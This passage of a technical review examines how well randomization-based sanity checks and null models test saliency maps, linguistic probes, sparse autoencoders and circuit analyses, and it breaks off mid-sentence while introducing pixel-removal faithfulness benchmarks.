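In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, a network has little to respond to except the digit. The correct saliency map for an untrained network may well highlight the digit, as the correct map for a trained network does. A perfect saliency method would then fail the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the same can happen with ordinary photographs, since most pictures in ImageNet, the standard collection, show one object in the middle.

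They expressed the problem as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the tester uses, so the tester should consider more than one task. If $E(x; M)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $M$, the effect of training is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained one. The original test is the special case in which $t$ is always a natural task such as naming the digit.

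Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks where the trained and random networks should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability one half and trained a network to detect the deletion. An intact digit is a valid input for both this task and the usual one, but on this task the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's. In another, they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from a group that included the espresso. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from the random network and from a network trained on ordinary ImageNet classes but not on this task covered both pictures. Plain gradients gave the same results, so on these tasks the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

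The evidence consists of example maps that the reader compares by eye, which the original study warned against. Still, the maps differ visibly, which is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights on every task.

"Confounding" is arguably the wrong word, though. Adebayo and colleagues held the image and the task fixed and changed only the weights, so they did measure the effect of the weights for that task. Yona and Greenfeld showed that the result doesn't generalize to other tasks. Someone debugging an ordinary photograph classifier still has a map that barely responds to the weights. Plain gradients did respond on the same network, but gradients can change for a bad reason, so this doesn't establish that a correct map should have responded too.

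### Noise and what survives the scrambling

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back to the pixels layer by layer, did badly in tests that randomized the model's weights. But these methods beat the gradient methods in tests that blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how far the class score fell. Some of the team had helped to invent LRP, so these critics also had a stake. Their explanation for the conflict has two parts, and readers can check both without relying on the team's word.

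One part concerns the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the factor is tiny, which counts as an excellent result because the map has "changed". A program that ignored the network and printed fresh static every time would get top marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, so they have an advantage over methods with smoother maps.

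The other part concerns the order of randomization. Randomizing from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful map must therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more similar.

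Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of positive inputs, $n_L$ large ones and $n_S$ small ones, and the large ones are at least $K$ times the size of the small ones. With random weights centred on zero, and given that the large group pushes the neuron up, the probability that the small group pushes it up even more is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

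This is about 3% for groups of equal size and $K = 10$. The regions that activated the lower layers therefore still dominate the map, regardless of the random weights above them.

Skip connections make the randomization test even less reliable. They add a layer's input to its output, so the signal can bypass a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections throughout, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed, which was correct because the network's output hadn't changed much either.

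Binder and colleagues still accept that a saliency map should depend on the model's weights, but they argue that the similarity score can only show whether randomization had an effect. Among methods that pass the test, a lower similarity doesn't mean a better explanation.

### Two revised tests and a better baseline

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), including two members of the same team, proposed two new versions of the weight test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and added them to Quantus, a free software library for evaluating explanations.

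The Smooth version averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomizes from the bottom layer up. As expected, the gradient methods did worse once the averaging removed some of their noise, while Guided Backpropagation's score barely changed. But the gap between the most and least sensitive methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. If noise were the main reason gradients look more sensitive, the gap should have shrunk much more.

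The Efficient version avoids comparing pairs of maps at all. It randomizes the whole network at once and computes

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, a measure of how evenly they spread across the bins. A random network should give a more disordered map, so a positive number is good. On this measure Guided Backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding.

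The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. A histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. If a map moved from the bird to the background but kept the same spread of values, it would score zero, just like a map that hadn't changed. The comparison also included a control that assigns scores at random, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP ranked below it, though by small margins.

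Hedström and colleagues checked the tests by adding small and large disturbances and recording whether the scores stayed stable under the small ones and changed under the large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, no version scored above 0.74, and the original beat the Efficient version in four of 16 settings. The yes-or-no test counts any change as a pass, so almost no method will fail it. All ten saliency methods changed somewhat when the weights were random, so Hedström and colleagues concluded that all of them pass, including Guided Backpropagation, the best-known failure.

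A tester can avoid picking a threshold by measuring how much the maps of two random networks differ. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting weather and climate models, does this with integrated gradients. It randomizes the weights with five seeds, then compares the random models' maps with the trained model's maps and with one another. The random models' maps always correlated less with the trained model's maps than with one another, so training changed the maps more than a new seed did. The maps also barely resembled the model's input, which rules out the five-pixel problem.

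This comparison catches both kinds of bad method. Both correlations are 1 for an edge detector and about zero for a program that prints static, so neither method's maps distinguish the trained model from another random one. However, the comparison can be too strict. If a method's maps for two random networks are already unrelated, as they may be for plain gradients, the correlation with the trained network can't be much lower, even if the method depends on every weight.

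### What a pass or a fail allows someone to claim

A failed test supports only the conclusion that, on this network and task, someone looking at the picture can't distinguish the trained network from a randomized one. That is enough reason to stop using the picture to debug that network. Before blaming the method, the tester should repeat the comparison with the signs kept and without the pixels that the formula sets to zero. They should also check that the network's output changed, and try a task on which the trained and random networks ought to respond to different parts of the image. If the method still fails, the case against it is strong.

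A pass supports an even weaker conclusion, that the weights have some influence on the map. This is necessary for a faithful explanation but far from sufficient. If the tester measured only similarity to the trained map, a pass doesn't show even that, because random noise would also pass. Passing is therefore no reason to call a method faithful or to rank it above another that also passed.

### Object detectors

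In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) were, as far as they knew, the first to apply the tests to object detectors, a different kind of vision model. A detector draws a box around each object and names it, so it has several outputs to explain, including the coordinates of the box. They tested Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. For each combination they scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomized model's map still looked like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible score was 7.

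| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation, the most famous failure in the original study, got a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because this detector has no ReLUs. The method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so on this model the two are identical. The caveat about Guided Backpropagation therefore didn't apply, but neither did its supposed advantage, and someone who read only the label on the heatmap would have known neither.

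When the weights were random, Faster R-CNN's Guided Backpropagation maps turned into a checkerboard, a failure the original study hadn't described. The pattern moved around, but its SSIM similarity score was still high because checkerboards look so alike.

Padmanabhan and colleagues based the scores on 15 images and their own judgement, and their reported results conflict. In the results section they say that all the methods pass the weight test, but in the conclusion they say that only EfficientDet-D0 gives explanations that pass both tests. Yet they describe running the label test only on a version of SSD trained to find marine debris, and every method passed. They also infer that some detectors are more interpretable than others, but they partly concede that this is hard to establish with two basic methods. The mechanisms are more convincing than the scores, because anyone can check whether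 a model contains ReLUs.

### Vision transformers

Two of the known problems should be worse in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Every block has one skip connection around its attention step and another around the step that follows, so randomizing a single block may leave the output nearly unchanged, as it did in ResNet-34. These models also usually use a smoother unit called GELU instead of the ReLU, so Guided Backpropagation will often reduce to the plain gradient, as it did on EfficientDet-D0. Both are predictions from the architecture rather than test results. A tester can check the first by comparing class scores before and after randomization, and the second by reading the model's code.

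*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) makes a transformer easier to explain by restricting how patches mix, so that the class score is a sum of separate contributions from the patches and the saliency map displays those contributions. The paper evaluates the maps by adding and removing parts of the image and tracking the model's confidence. Randomizing the weights of such a model may still be a worthwhile test. The map's values add up to the score, so they have to change when it does, but the picture could still look the same. The same is true of integrated gradients, which add up to the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline.

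### How later papers have used the test

The procedure has spread to other fields, though not always in the same form. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, adds noise to the weights instead of replacing them and averages the Spearman correlation over all layers to get a score for ranking methods, although the warning against such rankings had appeared four months earlier. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial images, uses the Efficient version. *REPEAT* (2024) applies that version to estimates of an explanation's uncertainty, although the argument that a random network should produce more disorder was about the explanations themselves.

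Reviews differ in which parts of this history they report. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes both original tests and repeats the finding that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model's weights and data, a stronger claim than the redesigned tasks support. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a catalogue of evaluation metrics, cites the critique by Binder and colleagues and the revised tests in its entry on the weight test. Readers who take only the formula from that entry may miss the caveats in those references.

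People who test a method they invented have an incentive to see it pass. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) introduces a method for explaining the similarity a model assigns to two inputs, and reports the Spearman correlation between maps before and after randomizing the model. Eleven of the 12 values in its table lie between −0.18 and 0.30. The twelfth, for one layer randomized alone, is 0.92. The paper cites the low correlations after randomizing the first layer and concludes that the maps depend strongly on the model. This may be right, since randomizing the layer that gave 0.92 might hardly have changed the model's output, but that would need to be checked before the 0.92 could count as a pass.

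*GNN-VIEW* also reports a pass, for an established method inside a new tool, and its comparison between random models makes the result more informative. The clear failures come from people testing methods invented by others. But these few papers were chosen because they ran the test, so they can't show how often inventors hide a failure. A method that fails badly may never be published, or its inventors may repair it first, which is what a sanity check is for. Finding out would require a record of the tests researchers ran before deciding what to publish.

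## Random controls for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A saliency method has no trained parts, so randomizing the network's weights removes everything learned. Probes and sparse autoencoders are trained on a model's activations, so they can pick up patterns from the data even when the network has learned nothing. Circuit searches compare so many candidate subsets of the network that one may fit by chance. Researchers therefore had to work out what to randomize for each method separately.

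### Random labels for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe that labels each word with its part of speech could just learn a list in which "walk" is a verb and "apple" is a noun. To use such a list, the probe only needs activations that reveal which word is present, and activations could reveal this even if the model did not represent verbs as a category.

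A control task measures how much a probe can learn in this way. The researcher gives each distinct word a random tag, so "walk" has the same tag wherever it occurs. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the random tags and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is called selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020) reused the control task in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, drawing the random tags in the same proportions as the real ones.

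A probe that memorizes perfectly still can't reach 100% on the random tags, because some words in the test text never appeared in training. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, worked out its accuracy as

$$1 - u \times e,$$

where $u$ is the share of test words that are new and $e$ is the error rate of always guessing the most common tag. Suppose that $u$ is 4% and $e$ is 75%, so the ceiling is 97%. A linear probe and a multilayer probe (a small neural network) both get 97% on the real tags. If the multilayer probe also gets 97% on the random tags, its selectivity is zero, and its success on the real tags is no evidence that the activations hold anything beyond the identity of each word. If the linear probe gets only 67% on the random tags, its selectivity is 30 points, and memorizing is unlikely to explain its success.

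These numbers are invented, but Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern in ELMo, an early language model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately as multilayer probes and were more selective. Multilayer probes were better at predicting grammatical links between words, and Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective with a fairly small loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, mostly didn't help.

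The control also complicated a comparison between ELMo's layers. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the second layer were substantially more selective. Which layer appears to represent parts of speech better therefore depends on the measure.

### What selectivity leaves out

Control tasks assume that a probe learns random labels without help from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this assumption by comparing a trained language model with a random one. With all three probing methods, accuracy on the random labels was substantially lower for the random model, so the probe alone can't account for the accuracy on the trained model.

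The likely reason is that a probe can memorize a tag for "walk" only if it can recognize "walk", and some representations make words easier to tell apart than others. Low selectivity can therefore come from a powerful probe or from a representation that preserves word identity well. This might partly explain the result for ELMo's second layer, if words are harder to recognize there. The problem can also reverse a ranking. The prompting method introduced in *Probing via Prompting* was the worst of the three by selectivity, but the comparison with a random model gave the opposite result.

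Pimentel and colleagues objected that random tags can produce a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like natural language. They proposed keeping the real tags and comparing the representation with a deliberately impoverished version of it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes*, argued that the two approaches have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, a score that reflects the probe's confidence.

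Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments are less reassuring than the theory. When they ranked probes by selectivity and by the alternative criterion, the Spearman correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They note that these are similar to the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low mean that a probe's rank on one criterion barely predicts its rank on the other. The choice between accuracy and cross-entropy seems to matter about as much as the choice of control.

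Voita and Titov instead measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. Each label the probe has to memorize adds to this number, so no subtraction is needed. They argue that this measure also removes the need to tune the probe's settings.

The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is more than the control can show. High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe memorized words, but the probe could still be relying on another feature that correlates with the real labels.

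### When a probe can memorize something else

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original recipe to part-of-speech data, with one random tag for each distinct word. The recipe is easy to apply to new languages, but the results may not be comparable between them. Many Bantu languages form long words from many parts, so more of the words in a test text will be absent from the training data. If $u$ were 20% instead of 4%, the ceiling in the earlier example would fall from 97% to 85%. A probe that memorized everything it could would then look 12 points more selective at the same accuracy on the real tags. Researchers who compare selectivity across languages should also report this ceiling.

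In other studies, the probe might memorize something larger than a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies the step-by-step working that language models write before an answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied the model's internal state at each point in this working into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes to predict which copied states would produce the right answer.

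Each reasoning trace yields hundreds of strongly correlated states. With a random split, a probe could do well on the test by recognizing questions from training, without learning anything general. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore split the data by question, so no probe was tested on a question it had trained on, and also ran control tasks. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. Probes trained on one task also beat chance on other tasks in 587 of 600 pairings, which memorizing questions can hardly explain.

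Splitting the data by question doesn't rule out a shortcut that works for every question. For example, if states near the end of the working succeed more often, a probe could learn to recognize late states. A researcher could control for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same relative position, which would preserve any effect of position and remove any other relationship between states and labels.

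In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models are bad at questions such as how many p's there are in "apple". For each letter, they trained linear probes to read the count from the model's activations, and no word appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They argue that control tasks don't apply to their work, because a memorized list of words would be useless on words the probe had never seen.

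They are right about memorized lists, because if the training and test sets shared no words, a probe trained on random tags would score at chance on the test set however powerful it was. Selectivity would then just be accuracy minus chance. According to Datta and colleagues, Hewitt and Liang themselves accept this kind of split as a valid precaution.

But the split still allows other shortcuts. "Apple" and "apples" are different words with the same number of p's, and their activations are probably similar. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe may not need to decode any spelling. Long words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could partly predict the count from length. Shuffling the counts among words of equal length would show how well it can do from length alone.

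The probes also leave doubt about Datta and colleagues' conclusion that models often compute the correct answer internally and then fail to express it. Each probe is trained for one letter, so the choice of letter comes from the probe, which could succeed even if the activations contained only the word's spelling. Datta and colleagues were justified in skipping the control task, but they still needed some control, such as training a probe to count the a's in a word on prompts that ask about its p's. If that probe worked equally well, the activations would contain the word's spelling but not necessarily the answer to the question. Their case doesn't depend on the probes alone, because they also used activation patching.

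### Interpretable latents in random transformers

For sparse autoencoders, an early check came out well. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This is how their result is described by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, who ran the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

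- *Trained* is the ordinary model.
- *Re-randomized including embeddings* replaces every weight matrix with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance. This includes the embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting vector.
- *Re-randomized excluding embeddings* does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, along with the matrix that turns the final activations back into tokens.
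- *Step-0* uses the weights the model had before training began.
- *Control* keeps the trained weights but feeds in fresh noise for every token, so the same word never has the same vector twice.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it had to predict from the description alone whether the latent was active on those tokens.

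On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found. The 2023 check was sound, but anyone who relied on it for a larger model would have been misled.

Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations had a similar problem. Another common measure is how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. This measure can't be compared between trained and random models, because a random model predicts text badly with either set of activations.

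The control helps to explain the high scores. Even with random embeddings, each token always has the same starting vector, and only the control removes this consistency. So a network probably needs little more than consistent token vectors to get a good score. A latent that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe correctly, whether the network is random or trained.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the versions. For each latent, they took the examples that activated it most and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

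$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. This entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers hold more abstract concepts. In the random models it tended to be lower and didn't show this rise.

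The noise-fed control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a good sign. But the control's descriptions were no better than chance, so entropy and auto-interpretability together can distinguish all three cases. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and acknowledge that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title attributes the problem to the metrics, which is closer to what the experiments support. It is still broader than the abstract, which limits the finding to "many settings", and token entropy, which is also an automated measure, did distinguish the models. People who know the paper only by title may take away a different warning depending on which title they saw. Neither title mentions that model size affected the results.

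### What a random network preserves

Heap and colleagues themselves discuss a strong objection, which is that a random network isn't empty. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so text already has a sparse structure before any model processes it. Suppose that the input to a layer is $x = Dz + \epsilon$, where $z$ is a long list of concept strengths that are mostly close to zero, $D$ turns them into a shorter vector, and $\epsilon$ is a little noise. A layer with random weights $W$ then produces

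$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon.$$

The directions have changed, but the same sparse list $z$ is still there for an autoencoder to find. On this view, the autoencoder has described the random network correctly, and it would be a mistake to conclude that training produced $z$.

Random networks may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed structured data and Gaussian noise through small random networks, and autoencoders could reconstruct both sets of outputs almost equally well from a few latents. They leave open whether the Pythia results come from structure the network preserves from its input or structure it adds.

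How well a random network scores probably depends on the kind of data. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the way words are. Someone who applies sparse autoencoders to proteins or audio can't assume that a random network will score as well as it did on text or as badly as it did on chess.

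### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds each latent's direction. They built three baselines:

| Baseline | What stays random | What can still learn |
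|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction of every latent | When each latent is active |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction, to within a cosine similarity of 0.8 | When each latent is active, and limited changes of direction |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern that activates each latent | The activation thresholds and the directions |

If a metric rewards autoencoders for finding the model's real features, fully trained autoencoders should beat these baselines easily. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with auto-interpretability and three other metrics. Explained variance measures how much of the activations the autoencoder reconstructs. Sparse probing predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from the single best latent. Causal editing changes latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for instance, while still giving French as the language spoken there.

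In their introduction, Korznikov and colleagues report a baseline score of 0.79 for explained variance, compared with 0.85 for full training. The corresponding scores are 0.87 and 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. They conclude that the baselines match full training.

But these four scores don't all come from the same baseline. The detailed results for one popular type of autoencoder, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, look less uniform:

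| Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for sparse probing came from the frozen decoder, which was far behind on explained variance and causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder did well on both but scored only 0.66 on sparse probing.

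Several of the scores also start well above zero. Guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing. The causal-editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, so the baselines had little improvement to match. One frozen autoencoder on Llama had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485. The comparison on layer 12 is more informative, and only the soft-frozen decoder kept up with the fully trained autoencoders there.

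The soft-frozen decoder is a weak null because it can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of up to about 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out a close match, but a latent that points partly towards a feature may still be useful.

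Both decoder baselines also still train the encoder, which has about 170 million weights at this size. This matters especially for auto-interpretability, which depends on when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. In the detailed results, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88, close to the 0.90 for full training. Freezing the encoder gives a better null for this metric, and only about 30% of latents then scored above 0.7. That is surprisingly many for random activation patterns, but the trained autoencoder did much better.

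The statistics don't show that the baselines match full training either. Over three random seeds, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The paper reports that roughly a quarter of the results on the last two metrics were non-significant, but 19 out of 60 is nearly a third. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods perform equally well.

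The best evidence for their main point comes from a stricter version of the soft-frozen decoder. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64. High scores on these metrics are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder's directions are the ones the language model uses, since an autoencoder can do well with directions that stay close to their random starting values.

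Korznikov and colleagues also respond to the objection that latents might be meaningful in groups even if they aren't individually. When they gave the probe the five best latents instead of one, the best baseline for each autoencoder was still only 3% to 8% behind the fully trained version. But on layer 12, the gap in the table grew from about 0.03 to 0.05, so the trained latents may work together slightly better than the random ones.

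They describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of autoencoder train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each metric separately. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics card, so training the new autoencoder and all three baselines with a single seed would take about 48 hours. They haven't tested related methods such as transcoders and don't claim that the gaps would be the same there.

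### Algorithms found in random networks

Circuit research can also find explanations in random networks, even though it intervenes on the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 that showed this. Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including in random networks. Sutter and colleagues showed that methods based on causal abstraction can produce explanations for random networks in general.

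In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to some part of the network's activations. The researcher then copies that part from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy. If the rule that matches variables to activations is flexible enough, this accuracy can be high even though the network doesn't implement the algorithm. A probe powerful enough to memorize its labels has a similar problem, and limiting the flexibility of the matching rule should help here as well.

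A comparison with random networks can't settle every dispute about circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with one input, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still correct. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no general preference for simplicity can break the tie, because swapping the two nodes doesn't change the network.

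The researcher needs another intervention. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A. Only the circuit with both nodes gets every case right. A random network would not have helped, because all three circuits describe the real network perfectly.

### Four kinds of failure and a general test

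*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them, so some were bound to look significant.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure in interpretability, and null models help with only some of them:

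| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, sample or settings, or on uncorrected multiple comparisons | Standard statistics |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly | Reporting the remaining error |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More varied interventions |
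| Mismatch between measure and claim | The study measures one thing and claims another, such as reporting that a model computes what a probe can merely decode | Null models, in many cases |

To test a finding against a null, the researcher applies the whole method to the trained model and records a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then creates $B$ randomized models, repeats the method on each and calculates

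$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random models that score at least } T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random models the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

The paper reports three experiments with 100 random models each. In one, linear probes predicted from BERT's activations whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the randomized models at any layer. At the usual 5% threshold, this means that at least five of the 100 random models did as well as the trained one at each layer. This doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the probes averaged the activations for all the words in a text, and words such as "terrible" can reveal a review's sentiment even after passing through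 random layers.

For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random models. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, and randomized its layers but not its embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and were clearly ahead by the final layers. A researcher who compared the model only with guessing might have credited the layers with location information that was mostly in the embeddings already. The embeddings were also trained, so this control shows only what the layers add.

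The paper goes too far in claiming that no dead-salmon results can remain after full randomization, because a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result for about one random network in 20. Its advice that $B$, the number of random models, needn't be large holds only for a single test. A simple correction for testing all 12 of BERT's layers requires a p-value below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random models.

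That is practical for probes, and some nulls need only one pass through the model. But with sparse autoencoders, a new one has to be trained for each random model. At the 12 hours that Korznikov and colleagues report, even 20 random models would take 240 hours for one layer.

### Choosing what to destroy and what to keep

A good null destroys the thing the claim is about and keeps everything else that could produce the same score. The right choice therefore depends on the claim:

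| What the null randomizes | What it keeps | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, with one random label per word | The model and the identity of each word | The probe relies on more than memorized words |
| Input vectors, with fresh noise each time | The trained weights | The score depends on consistent input |
| All the weights, at their trained scale | The architecture and the identity of each token | Training produced the finding |
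| The layers but not the embeddings | Whatever the embeddings contain | The layers add something |
| The autoencoder's encoder | The trained language model | The autoencoder learned when its latents should be active |

A random control is too easy to beat if it destroys too much structure. Almost any language model will score better than one fed with noise, so beating that control isn't evidence that the model has learned concepts. Untrained weights can also differ in scale from trained ones, which may affect a score regardless of what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues therefore matched the scale in their re-randomized models, which resembled the trained models more closely than the step-0 models did.

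A null can also destroy too little, as the soft-frozen decoder does. A random rotation of the activations, one of the nulls suggested in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is an extreme case. It is a sensible test of a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes them all together. But it is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match, which gives the same accuracy as before.

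The choice becomes harder in a new field, where researchers may not know what a random network preserves. For example, the hypothetical team's probe decoded speakers' accents from a speech-recognition model with 90% accuracy. The probe might recognize individual speakers, so the team should keep each speaker's recordings entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The sound also carries the accent, so the team should repeat the probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe reaches 85% accuracy on that copy, the team can still report that accent is decodable from the trained model, but at most five points of the accuracy are evidence of anything the model learned.

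## Faithfulness benchmarks and how far their scores can be trusted

A random control can show that a finding beats chance, but researchers choosing between methods also want a ranking. Faithfulness benchmarks rank methods by scoring them on a known problem, such as that a saliency map may highlight pixels the model ignores. To test for this, a benchmark designer removes the highlighted pixels, records how far the class score falls, and averages the falls over many images. The average makes methods easy to compare, but the ranking can change with the images, the model and the way of removing pixels, and the average alone doesn't show which of these were used.

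### Removing the pixels that a map ranks highest

Removal tests for saliency maps go back to at least 2015. The tester overwrites the pixels one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the class score $f$. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve,

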